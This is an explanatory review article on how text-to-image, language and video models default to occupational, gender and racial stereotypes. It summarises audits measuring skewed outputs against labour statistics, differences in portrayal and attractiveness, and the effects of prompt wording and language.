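# Occupational, gender and racial stereotypes in AI-generated content

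## What counts as a stereotype in generated content?

Generative AI models produce new pictures, text or sound from a written request, called a prompt. Text-to-image models produce pictures, and large language models produce text. The prompt specifies much less than the output contains. For example, "a photo of a nurse" specifies only the occupation and the medium, but the picture will show a particular person, whom viewers will take for a man or a woman and for a member of some racial group. The model has to supply that apparent gender and race. This is an underspecified prompt, which *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines as one that names no sociodemographic attribute.

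Generated portraits of an occupation can be remarkably uniform. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) used six freely downloadable image models to generate portraits of nurses, collecting 100 images from each model for each of five wordings. All 3,000 nurses were women. In the United States, 87.3 per cent of registered nurses were women in 2025, according to the official labour statistics in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). Race also follows a pattern. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 nurses with an older model, Stable Diffusion XL, and their classifier labelled 64 per cent of them White, 24 per cent Black and 2 per cent Asian.

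"Woman" and "White" in these results refer to perceived gender and perceived race, which an observer or a piece of software judges from the image. A generated person has no identity to check that judgment against. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out that software therefore cannot misgender a generated person, although sorting images this way still reinforces the categories.

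### How a request becomes a default

A generative model learns the structure of its training data and then produces new samples that resemble that data (Klenk, 2025, *The Ethics of Generative AI*). Each sample is drawn from a range of possible outputs, some far more probable than others, rather than looked up as a stored answer.

Many image models generate pictures by a process called diffusion, which starts from random noise, like the static on an untuned television. At each step the model predicts how to alter the noise so that it looks more like a picture fitting the request, and a few dozen steps produce a finished image. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so changing the seed gives a different nurse for the same request. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *Strike a POSE* that the first steps fix the layout, and that the gender the model follows during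 those steps tends to persist. When they switched the gender word afterwards, as few as half the images showed the new gender.

Language models generate text one word fragment at a time. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) describes the possible texts as a tree. Every opening branches into possible continuations, each with its own probability, and a finished text is a single path through the branches. To see where the paths tend to lead, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, for about 200 short love stories centred on a nurse. Three other language models judged each story, and on a scale from 0 to 1 they gave "the nurse is female" an average score of 0.73 and "the nurse is male" 0.02. Roughly a quarter of the verdicts were for neither.

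A single output is therefore very weak evidence of a stereotype. If a model matched the American nursing workforce exactly, one image of a nurse would show a woman 87 times in 100, and ten images in a row would all show women about a quarter of the time. A hundred in a row would all show women about once in 800,000 attempts. Repeated outputs are needed to identify the default, meaning what a model most often supplies in answer to an underspecified prompt. *DefaultShift* (2026) illustrates this with pictures of objects. Each picture looks plausible by itself, and only a batch reveals that the same few colours keep returning.

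The number of images a study needs per prompt depends on what it is trying to measure. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated three images for each of many hundreds of prompts, enough to distinguish a consistent tendency from a single unusual result. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 400 images for each of a handful of prompts in order to report percentages. The larger sample also showed how much a model's default can depend on wording. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced a man 99 per cent of the time for "a human being" and a woman 72.5 per cent of the time for "someone". Describing a "model's default" without giving the prompt can therefore be misleading.

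### When a default is a stereotype

A stereotype is a widely shared, simplified belief about what the members of a group are like. The people who look at images hold these beliefs, so researchers need evidence from outside the images before they can call an output stereotyped. A model can have a strong default that is not a stereotype. For example, FLUX.1-dev, one of the six models that Vandewiele and colleagues tested, drew 77 per cent of its surgeons as women, which runs against the familiar picture of the surgeon as a man.

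Dai and colleagues took that evidence from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of stereotypes that people wrote down to test language models. Twelve raters then reviewed 100 of the resulting associations. They agreed that the association was a real stereotype in 76 per cent of judgments and said it was not in 7 per cent. Only about a third of the 4,705 candidates produced a lean in the stereotyped direction from the image model Qwen-Image, and the benchmark keeps only the prompts that did. In its main result, 52 per cent of Qwen-Image's pictures for neutral prompts showed the stereotype and 5 per cent showed its opposite. Because the prompts were selected for this lean, these figures should not be read as rates for image requests in general. Two newer commercial models, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, also leaned towards the stereotype on the same prompts.

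Labour statistics offer an easier test. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* counts an image as congruent with a stereotype when the gender shown matches the majority in that occupation. The image generator Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of 67 job titles. Eight of those 11 jobs have published figures, and American women are the majority in seven of the eight. But the test uses employment figures in place of people's beliefs, and the two can differ. American scientists, for example, are close to evenly split between women and men, so a majority rule is almost no use for judging images of them, even though the stereotypical scientist is plainly a man.

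### Five findings that run together

The 3,000 nurse portraits illustrate several problems at once, which helps explain why "bias" covers so many different results. Distinguishing five of these problems is useful because fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

In a *lopsided mix*, one group makes up far more of the outputs than the others. Balestrio found that, across four neutral descriptions of a person, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 94 per cent women and GPT Image 1.5 produced 71 per cent men. Both produced about 96 per cent White people. The opposite gender defaults cannot both reflect one common stereotype of "a person", and a count alone cannot show whether either does.

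A *stereotyped portrayal* concerns how a person is shown, regardless of who that person is. Chakraborty and colleagues prompted models for a man and a woman in the same job, starting from the same noise. The models nearly always drew the requested gender, so counting men and women would not reveal a problem. But the men were shown working, while the women smiled or posed for the camera. Similarly, *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* reports that Midjourney and ChatGPT, tested in 2023 and 2024, showed nurses holding patients' hands and comforting them but not giving medical treatment.

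*Bias amplification* means that the outputs are more lopsided than a reference distribution, in the same direction. The reference can be an even split or the actual workforce, for example. Nursing is a modest case, with women making up 87 per cent of the workforce and 100 per cent of the nurses in the outputs. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, found a much larger one in four versions of Stable Diffusion. Women are 48 per cent of American scientists in the category they used, but between 1 and 18 per cent of the scientists in the images.

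Some gaps between images and workforce, however, reverse the real majority rather than amplify it. Women are 74 per cent of teachers in the same labour statistics, but one version of Stable Diffusion depicted teachers as women only 17 per cent of the time. Gupta and Brown include this reversal in what they call the "amplification gap". Hao and colleagues use "stereotype amplification" in another sense, for prompts that name a group and produce a demeaning picture of it.

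Whether generated content counts as stereotyped also depends on the statistics it is compared with. *BAFIS* (2026) compared newer image models with German labour statistics and found no more bias in the images than in the workforce, whereas earlier work using American figures had found more. The choice of occupational category matters even within one country. The 48 per cent figure for scientists is an average that includes both physicists, about 20 per cent of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75 per cent of whom are.

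*Homogenisation* means that a model depicts the members of a group as more alike than they are. AlDahoul and colleagues had Stable Diffusion XL generate 1,000 faces for each of six racial groups and measured how closely the faces within each group resembled one another. White faces varied most and Middle Eastern faces least; nearly all the Middle Eastern men had beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. Because the study compared the generated groups only with one another, it shows which group's faces varied least but not how much less each group varied than real people do. A set of images with an even racial mix could still be homogenised in this sense. Some authors, including Rios-Sialer, use the word more loosely for any loss of diversity in a model's output.

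*Erasure* is the near or total absence of a group from outputs where one could expect to see it. If the nurse portraits had matched the American workforce, about 380 of the 3,000 would have shown men. In Balestrio's 1,600 images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, the classifying software labelled nobody Black or Asian. Erasure is the extreme case of a lopsided mix, but it gives users less chance to discover that the model can draw a group unprompted. Someone who sees one Black person in fifty images does learn this.

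### Two kinds of harm

Researchers usually divide the harms from such outputs into two kinds. Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted, or from its absence. Allocative harm occurs when someone denies a group a job, a loan, a service or another resource. A credit-scoring model can cause allocative harm directly, because lenders use its output to make decisions about particular applicants. Most complaints about generated content concern representational harm, because nobody uses a picture of a nurse, for example, to make a decision about a particular person. The complaints are about the impression the picture gives viewers of who nurses are.

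Depiction and allocation are not fully separate, because people who make decisions also look at pictures. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested whether pictures can affect decisions by having 570 American adults evaluate applicants for a customer-service post in a simulated hiring task. Participants were randomly assigned to see some applicants with unaltered photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness. Everyone also judged the same set of other candidates, shown with photographs of real people. Participants who had seen the generated faces rated these real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and advanced fewer of them to interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The experiment tested beauty rather than occupational stereotypes, and the hiring was simulated,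 so it shows a way depiction could affect allocation but not how much it does in practice. Generated text can affect decisions more directly. If an employer asks a language model to write a reference or summarise an application, the person deciding reads any stereotyped phrase it contains.

### Search results and word embeddings

Researchers had studied stereotypes in both images and text before generative models were in wide use. In 2015 Kay and colleagues examined the images that search engines return for the names of occupations. According to Balestrio's summary of that study and its successors, searches for "doctor" or "engineer" brought up mostly men. A search engine ranks existing photographs and shows dozens at a time, so a user can notice the skew. An image generator typically returns only one or a few pictures of invented people, so the same skew is spread over thousands of users,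 none of whom sees enough of it to recognise a pattern.

A year later, in 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that word embeddings contain occupational stereotypes. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so that words used in similar ways end up close together. The distances between words reflected stereotypes such as the one in the paper's title, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Gupta and Brown note that such associations carry over into the tasks for which engineers use the embeddings.

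### What the evidence leaves out

Research since then has been plentiful but focused largely on occupations. The workforce figures it uses are mostly American, so findings of "amplification" mean less to a user in Lagos or Jakarta. Samples are also often small, and *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that most studies use fewer than 200 prompts and at most 20 images for each. If 20 images split evenly between men and women, the true share of either could be anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 per cent.

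The categories these studies use are coarse. Of the 36 papers in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), six looked beyond two genders. *Prompting Away Stereotypes* (2025) is typical in using three labels for race (Asian, Black and White). It left out Hispanic, Indigenous and non-binary people because too few appeared for reliable statistics. That is a sound statistical reason, but it means these studies can report least about the groups that image models draw least often.

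## Who appears when an image prompt names only a job?

In most audits of image generators, the auditor requests many pictures of people in different jobs, mentions no gender or race, and examines who appears. This method was already common in 2023. In "Stable Bias" (2023), Luccioni and colleagues compared the sets of pictures for different occupations without labelling each person's gender or race. Bianchi and colleagues found in the same year that simple prompts naming a job or a personality trait produced images that exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities. Bloomberg also published an analysis of Stable Diffusion, an early image model that anyone could download.

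Early image models already differed from one another. Cho and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's pictures for neutral job prompts concentrated more heavily on one gender or skin tone than minDALL-E's did, according to *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), which itself audited DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the early figures are a poor guide to what a user gets today.

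### Men in most jobs, women in a few

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial image generators in July and August 2025, using the same 75 prompts, each describing a person at work. The job was one that people associate with men in 25 prompts, with women in 25, and with neither in 25. Each model produced one picture per prompt, except that two Amazon models refused ten requests between them, which left 965 pictures. An AI judge then decided whether each picture showed a man.

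Contreras's company, Aymara, sells evaluations of this kind. Its software wrote the prompts and scored the pictures. Aymara has not published all the prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. A human rater checked 140 of the pictures and agreed with the software on 135.

Men appeared in 93.0 per cent of the pictures for male-stereotyped jobs, 68.3 per cent for non-stereotyped jobs and 22.5 per cent for female-stereotyped jobs. In American labour statistics, men's average share of these jobs is 81.1, 49.8 and 17.0 per cent respectively. The pictures of male-stereotyped jobs showed bias amplification, since men's share was about 12 percentage points higher than in the American workforce. The gap was about 8 points when compared with worldwide labour statistics.

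Contreras found no amplification for female-stereotyped jobs. The paper's text says these pictures contained fewer men than the workforce, but its own averages show slightly more, 22.5 per cent against 17.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Men were at least as common in the pictures as in employment in all three groups of jobs. This may be because the models tend to draw men in general, in addition to having stereotypes about particular jobs. The two tendencies would reinforce each other in male-stereotyped jobs and partly cancel out in female-stereotyped ones. Some female-stereotyped jobs differed greatly from the average, and in one the share of men was 60 percentage points higher in the pictures than in the workforce.

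Independent researchers found the same asymmetry with many more pictures. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* covers 575 occupations and five freely downloadable models, with up to 200 pictures per occupation from each model. American statistics give the share of women for 365 of those occupations. Depending on the model, the pictures exaggerated the male majority in 79 to 88 per cent of occupations where most workers are men, but exaggerated the female majority in only 41 to 63 per cent of those where most are women.

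Manual work produced the most extreme results. Women made up about 1 per cent of the people in pictures of construction jobs, compared with 96 per cent in nursing jobs. However, prompts about jobs are an unusually severe test of bias. Results were much more mixed when the prompt placed a person next to an everyday object, and the typical share of women was around 40 per cent.

### Similar totals, different pictures

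The 13 commercial models differed considerably. Men appeared in 46.7 per cent of the pictures from Runway's Gen-4 and 73.3 per cent of those from Recraft V3. These overall shares can be misleading, because opposite stereotypes cancel out. Gen-4 came close to an even total by drawing men in nearly all the male-stereotyped jobs and almost none of the female-stereotyped ones. The table gives the percentage of pictures showing a man for six of the models that Contreras tested.

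| Model | Male-stereotyped jobs | Non-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 | 100 | 96 | 24 | 73 |
| FLUX1.1 pro | 100 | 80 | 28 | 69 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96 | 88 | 16 | 67 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96 | 44 | 16 | 52 |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64 | 44 | 38 | 49 |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96 | 40 | 4 | 47 |

It helps to separate stereotyped jobs from those without a stereotype. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 gave identical results for stereotyped jobs, but for the other jobs GPT Image 1 generated images of men twice as often as Imagen 4.

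Nova Canvas had the smallest difference between male- and female-stereotyped jobs, and the only one that Contreras could not distinguish from chance. That difference was still 26 points, though, and with about 25 pictures in each group, it could easily be real. Amazon's older model, Titan, also scored relatively well, but it refused nine of the 25 prompts for male-stereotyped jobs. Most of these were for authority figures, which it might well have drawn as men. Contreras takes the differences between models as evidence that developers can reduce stereotyping if they choose to. That is reasonable, but Contreras tested only the models' outputs and so could not tell what Amazon had done differently.

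Models that anyone can download differ at least as much. Besides nurses, Vandewiele and colleagues had their six models draw four other hospital jobs, again with 100 pictures for each of the five wordings, and sorted all 15,000 pictures by hand. The models all drew only women as nurses but agreed on little else. Averaged over the wordings, the share of men ranged across models from 9 to 100 per cent for paramedics and from 17 to 100 per cent for hospital directors. Five models drew surgeons as men at least 92 per cent of the time, while FLUX.1-dev did so only 23 per cent of the time.

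FLUX.1-dev drew mostly women in four of the five jobs, but another study's results contradict the idea that it favours women in general. Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025), in *T2IBias*, generated 100 pictures of each of ten professions with five downloadable models, including FLUX.1-dev. Only 3 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's corporate chief executives were women, whereas 80 per cent of its hospital directors were women when Vandewiele and colleagues used their simplest wording. Both jobs are senior management posts, but the two studies phrased their prompts differently, so either the job or the wording could explain the difference.

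### Who is White, and in which jobs

Contreras recorded only gender, as did Vandewiele and colleagues. Sufian and colleagues also recorded race, and they used people instead of software to label the pictures. Nine labellers, including Black, Latino-Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian and White people, independently assigned every picture to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders. The researchers accepted the majority's choice and excluded pictures on which there was no consensus.

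White people dominated the output of four of the five models. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 they made up 60 to 85 per cent of the people shown, depending on the job, and 27 per cent of its lawyers were Black. In the older SDXL 1.1 the White share was 76 to 95 per cent. FLUX.1-dev showed every chief executive and nearly every engineer and lawyer as White, but its nurses and caregivers were more mixed.

Kandinsky 3.0 had the sharpest racial divide between jobs. White people made up 70 to 90 per cent of most professions, but 75 per cent of its caregivers were Black. The study reports race and gender separately, so it shows how they combine only when everyone pictured in a job is of one race or gender. All of Kandinsky's caregivers were women, so three-quarters of them were Black women. All of FLUX.1-dev's chief executives were White and 97 per cent were men, so 97 per cent were White men. A count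 of gender alone would miss that most of Kandinsky's female caregivers were Black.

The fifth model, Qwen-Image, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. It drew East Asian people 95 to 99 per cent of the time in nine of the ten professions. The exception was politicians, 98 per cent of whom were White. A user in China might find the East Asian default unremarkable, but probably not the White politicians. Sufian and colleagues rank Qwen-Image as the most biased of the five models. They also conclude that White men dominate high-status jobs in all five, but that cannot be true of Qwen-Image's chief executives. The study did not compare any of its racial shares with a real workforce, so it shows what the models' defaults are but not how far they exaggerate real patterns.

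#### Skin tone

Some audits measure skin tone as well as race, because skin tone can vary widely among people of the same race and racial categories differ between countries. The oldest common scale, Fitzpatrick's, has six types from pale to very dark. It originally described how skin reacts to the sun, mostly in White people, and it distinguishes poorly between darker tones. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and covers darker skin better.

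To measure the skin tone of generated faces, Balestri first corrected the colours, because image models often add warm or dramatic lighting. The correction used the bright parts of the background as a reference for white. Software then masked out the eyes, lips, eyebrows and other areas that are not bare skin, found the dominant colours in the remaining skin, and matched them to the nearest tone on each scale.

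Balestri asked for pictures of "a person" or "someone" without naming a job, so the results show the models' defaults before a job title is added. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced people with the two palest Fitzpatrick skin types in 89 to 94 per cent of pictures, depending on the wording. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced darker skin on average. For "a person", 54 per cent of its pictures showed the third type and 18 per cent the fourth, but the two darkest types were almost absent.

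Average skin tone is a poor substitute for counting which racial groups appear. Both systems drew almost only White people. The people Gemini drew had darker skin on average, but GPT Image 1.5 produced all 38 of the people whom the software classified as Black. Make-up may explain part of the difference in tone, because Gemini drew mostly women and Balestri noticed that the generated women often wore blush, which makes the measured skin colour warmer and darker.

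### Changing one word

The figures above depend on the wording of the prompt, sometimes heavily. Vandewiele and colleagues tested this by asking for a plain portrait of each hospital worker and then for an "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" one. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, 79 per cent of paramedics were men in plain portraits, 94 per cent in corporate ones and 21 per cent in beautiful ones. With FLUX.1-dev, 17 per cent of surgeons were men in plain portraits, 67 per cent in corporate ones and 5 per cent in beautiful ones.

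Compared with the plain portraits, the word "beautiful" lowered the share of men in 18 of the 30 combinations of model and job and raised it in none. Vandewiele and colleagues also conclude that "corporate" favours men, but their detailed counts support this less well. "Corporate" raised the share of men in seven combinations and lowered it in ten. Most of the large increases came from FLUX.1-dev, while in HiDream-I1-dev the word cut the share of men among hospital directors from 72 to 25 per cent.

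Asking for a "neutral" portrait did not make the results neutral either. FLUX.1-dev drew 17 per cent of surgeons as men and Qwen-Image drew 100 per cent, with or without the word. Some defaults, such as the female nurse, stayed the same under every wording.

Describing a job instead of naming it can also reduce the share of men in the images. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* reports a test in which Midjourney received two prompts for each of 67 occupations. One named the job, as in "portrait of a doctor", and the other described it, as in "someone who helps people in hospital". When the prompt named the job, Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of the 67 occupations and a man for 82.1 per cent. With the descriptions, the share of men fell to 65.7 per cent.

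Each occupation had only one picture per wording, so a change in any single job could be chance. The direction of the changes is more convincing. The depicted gender changed in 15 occupations, and in 13 of these, including architect, astronaut and firefighter, a man became a woman. Only the florist and the interior designer changed from a woman to a man. It is less clear which part of the wording was responsible, because the descriptive example both removes the job title and adds the word "someone".

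That word alone switches GPT Image 1.5's default from men to women. Balestri got men in 92 per cent of its pictures with "an individual" and 64 per cent with "a person". Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew at least 86 per cent women whatever the wording. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* also varied these words and found only slight effects in the five downloadable models it tested. A phrase that helps with one system may therefore not help with another.

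### Changing the language

In English, "doctor" can mean a man or a woman. German has a masculine form, "Doktor", and a feminine one, "Doktorin". By convention, speakers also use the masculine when they do not know or specify the person's gender, which linguists call the generic masculine. Someone who writes an ordinary prompt in German may therefore give the model a hint about gender that someone writing in English does not.

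*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such differences matter, using five multilingual models and nine languages. Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish have gendered nouns for people. English and Japanese have only gendered pronouns, and the researchers count Korean and Chinese as having no grammatical gender. Native speakers corrected the translations of 150 job titles and 20 descriptions such as "an ambitious person". The researchers generated 100 pictures for each prompt with each model, more than 1.8 million in total.

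The researchers measured how far each prompt's results were from an even split and averaged the distances. If 90 of 100 accountants are men, the distance is 0.9 minus 0.5, or 0.4. The highest possible score is 0.5. If each image were equally likely to show a man or a woman, the score would be about 0.04, because 100 images would rarely split exactly evenly.

Across all the jobs, the researchers found no clear link between a language's grammar and its bias score, though grammar can change individual pictures. With the same model and settings, the English word "lawyer" produced a woman's face and the generic masculine in other languages produced a man's. But models also stereotyped jobs in Chinese and Korean, and one model, MultiFusion, was much more biased in Spanish than in French. TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025) points out that those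 two languages mark the gender of job titles in the same way.

A low score in some languages was also no sign of fairness, because a model cannot apply a stereotype about a job if it cannot process the word for that job. When the researchers tested certain models in languages they had not been trained on, the scores were close to those of a coin toss, but the pictures often had little to do with the job. MultiFusion, for instance, largely failed to depict a pilot when the prompt was in Japanese or Arabic.

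Friedrich and colleagues then tried three other ways of phrasing the jobs:

- Explicitly feminine titles produced almost only women in every language. The models were therefore able to draw women in these jobs and simply did not do so by default.
- Descriptions such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" reduced the bias on average but left much of it in place. They also made the models somewhat less likely to produce a recognisable face.
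- The German "gender star", as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer of any gender, reduced the bias slightly. It could turn a man into a woman but did not usually do the reverse.

The researchers trace the one-sided effect of the star to how a model splits words into fragments before processing them. "Jurist\*in" becomes the stem "Jurist", the star and the feminine ending "in". The feminine "Juristin" becomes the same fragments without the star. The star is rare in training data and has little influence, so the model treats a word intended to include everyone much like the word for a female lawyer.

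### Video

Researchers have studied video generators less than image generators, and both available audits examine Sora, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) reports that Sora's videos of occupations showed strong stereotypes, and that secretaries, for example, were always women.

The more detailed audit covers race as well. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, generated 30 five-second videos for each of 17 occupations, each showing a face against a grey background. They did not count men and women directly. Instead, they used software that converts each video into a list of numbers, so that similar videos have similar lists. For each video of an engineer, say, they calculated

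association = average similarity to videos of men − average similarity to videos of women.

They then divided the average association for the job by how much it varied between videos. A result above zero means the job's videos look more like those of men, and researchers conventionally regard 0.8 as a large effect. They repeated the calculation with videos of White and Black Americans.

The larger the share of men or White people in an American occupation, the more strongly its videos resembled those of men or White people, with correlations of 0.93 for gender and 0.83 for race (1 would be a perfect match). Correlations this high mean that the jobs come in nearly the same order in the videos as in the workforce, but the proportions may still differ.

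The results for race also leaned towards White people overall. The average effect in that direction was 0.93 for five occupations that people associate with White workers, such as lawyer and scientist. Even for the five associated with Black workers, such as bus driver, janitor and postal worker, it was 0.27. Still images show a similar pattern for gender, with a general tendency to draw men in addition to the stereotypes about particular jobs.

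The scores probably understate the gender stereotypes in some occupations. Human viewers saw a man in more than 27 of the 30 videos of doctors, and likewise for engineers and software developers, yet the calculated effects were only small to medium. Sun and colleagues suggest that work clothes interfered with the comparison. They also generated more elaborate scenes for four of the occupations, to check that the results were not limited to faces on a grey background, and found the same stereotypes. Neither audit covers later video generators, including Sora 2, which adds sound and so must also generate voices.

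### Are newer systems better?

Newer models produce more convincing pictures, but the evidence that they stereotype less is mixed. Among the models that Vandewiele and colleagues tested, users of a public ranking site rated HunyuanImage 2.1, from September 2025, the best for quality and Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, fifteenth. Yet in plain portraits, men made up 100 per cent of HunyuanImage 2.1's paramedics and 97 per cent of its hospital directors, compared with 82 and 84 per cent for Stable Diffusion XL. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* found that the larger models it tested were not noticeably less biased than the smaller ones.

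Other comparisons are more favourable, at least for gender. *BiasIG* (2026) compared eight downloadable models and reports that all but the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, were relatively balanced between the sexes. The balanced models included Stable Diffusion XL, which drew only female nurses and almost only male surgeons in the hospital study, so a model can score as balanced over many prompts and still be skewed within one job. The comparison with German workers in *BAFIS* also favoured newer models, but Gupta and Brown's *Newer Is Not Fairer* reached the conclusion in its title after comparing four versions of Stable Diffusion.

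There is less sign of progress on race. The same models that *BiasIG* found relatively balanced by sex produced images with little racial diversity. Balestri tested commercial systems in the latest versions available in January 2026, and nearly everyone in the images was still White.

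## How are women, men and racial groups portrayed differently in generated images?

Stereotyped portrayal can survive an even mix of men and women, because the model also chooses each person's age, expression, pose, clothes and setting.

### Who does the work

An early large comparison, *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), examined 15,300 pictures of 153 occupations from OpenAI's DALL-E 2. More women than men smiled and had their heads tilted down, particularly in jobs where most workers are women. These differences were larger than in Google Images.

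That study looked for particular facial cues, but Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to find differences that nobody had thought to look for. They compared matched pictures of men and women in 20 jobs, generated by four downloadable models. An AI system described each picture under eight headings, such as activity, gaze and objects. The researchers instructed it to write "the person" and never to guess gender, age or status. They turned the descriptions into a fixed list of visual features before comparing men with women, so differences between the two groups could not influence which features they chose.

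All four models showed the contrast between working men and posing women. Men were also more likely to be looking down at their work, and men, rather than women, had the tools of the job, such as the hose, mop or gavel. Men also had more watches and glasses, which the prompt did not call for. A lowered head can mean different things. In DALL-E 2's images, women lowered their heads more than men did, but in this later audit mostly men looked down, and they were looking at their work.

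To find out how much of this came from the job, Chakraborty and colleagues also requested plain photographs of men and women with no occupation. They then calculated

job-specific gap = gap with the job named − gap with no job named.

The models showed men as more active than women only when the prompt named a job. For example, they showed only the man cooking when asked for two chefs, but showed both people posing when asked for a man and a woman. Bare shoulders were about 60 percentage points more common among women than men in plain portraits, but this gap disappeared when the people wore work clothes.

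The gap in posture and activity tended to be larger in jobs where few women work. Apart from that tendency, the jobs with the largest gaps varied widely between models, so an audit of one model is little help in predicting how another will portray a particular job.

Settings also differ. For example, a male hairdresser might appear in a barbershop. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* found that everyday scenes showed women mostly in situations involving care or other people, and men in technical or physical work.

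### Smiles, tilted heads and youth

The way a study measures smiles can affect whether it finds a gender difference. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) requested 384 portraits of "a man" and 384 of "a woman" from three systems. Everyone smiled in DALL-E 3's portraits, nearly everyone in Stable Diffusion XL's, and almost nobody in Midjourney's. Counting smiles would have shown practically no gender difference in any of the systems, so the researchers measured how sharply the lips curved in the smiling faces. The average angle was 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men.

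Women also tilted their heads sideways slightly more than men, at an average of 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6. Most of that difference came from DALL-E 3, and Midjourney showed no clear difference. Men's faces filled 13 per cent of the picture, compared with 10 per cent for women's. Psychologists call this "face-ism", and earlier research links a more prominent face to judgments of competence. Stable Diffusion XL showed no such difference, apparently because it produced close-ups of everyone in response to the word "portrait".

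The gap in smiling is easier to see in pictures of people at work. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that 73 per cent of the women generated by DALL-E 3 and Ideogram smiled, compared with 30 per cent of the men. Women also smile more than men in real photographs, including a century of American yearbooks, so a gap alone does not show that a model exaggerates. The comparison between DALL-E 2 and Google Images is better evidence of exaggeration, but OpenAI has long since replaced DALL-E 2.

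Age was the most consistent difference Chakraborty and colleagues measured. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and model, and the average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the model. In three of the four models, the gap was wider in better-paid jobs, such as lawyer, doctor and executive.

### Attractiveness

Image generators also make people attractive by default. Alvero and colleagues, who ran the hiring experiment with generated faces, audited 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. Their prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national terms with two sexes and eight jobs, for example asking for a Nigerian female lawyer, and never mentioned looks. Each generator produced five pictures per combination, plus others from prompts that left out one of the terms. The researchers compared the resulting 51,300 faces with 89,435 photographs of real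 people.

Three programs scored the faces for attractiveness. The two primary measures, SCUT and MEBeauty, are neural networks trained to predict how attractive people would find a photographed face. SCUT was trained on Chinese observers' ratings of Asian and White faces, and MEBeauty on ratings of a multi-ethnic collection. The third program, CelebA/SwinFace, was a cross-check. It estimates whether a face fits the label "attractive" as used in a set of celebrity photographs. In addition, 550 American adults rated a sample of 1,374 generated and photographed faces on a scale from 1 to 7.

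Faces from 24 of the 27 generators scored higher than the photographs on both primary measures. People gave the photographs an average rating of 3.1. They rated the faces from all 23 generators with enough faces in the sample higher, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Participants in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* also found AI-generated faces more attractive than real ones. An earlier study of computer-generated faces found the opposite, possibly because those faces looked less realistic.

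The automated scores also differed by race, with White-prompted faces scoring higher than Black- and Nigerian-prompted faces in every generator on both primary measures. White faces ranked highest on SCUT and Korean faces ranked highest on MEBeauty. Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces ranked in the bottom three on all three measures, with Nigerian faces last.

The gap between White and Black faces was similar in high-prestige jobs, such as doctor, and lower-prestige ones, such as cook, so a set of generated doctors with an even racial mix would still show it. Newer models do not reliably narrow the gap. In FLUX.2 it was more than twice as large as in FLUX.1-dev on SCUT and more than three times as large on MEBeauty.

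#### Is the racial gap in the faces or in the software?

Software that learns from people's judgments can also learn their prejudices, and SCUT's training photographs showed only Asian and White people. Alvero and colleagues therefore applied the same software to photographs of real people. If the gap came only from the software's bias toward White faces, it should have been about as large in these photographs, but it was much smaller.

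They also calculated how much each group gained from being generated instead of photographed, and compared the gains:

extra gain for White faces = (generated White − photographed White) − (generated Black − photographed Black).

If the software adds a fixed number of points to every White face, those points cancel out here. The extra gain was still positive on all three measures.

| Measure | White–Black gap in photographs | White–Black gap in generated faces | Extra gain for White faces |
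|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

Each gap is on its measure's own scale, but the extra gain is in standardised units, so it does not equal the difference between the two gaps.

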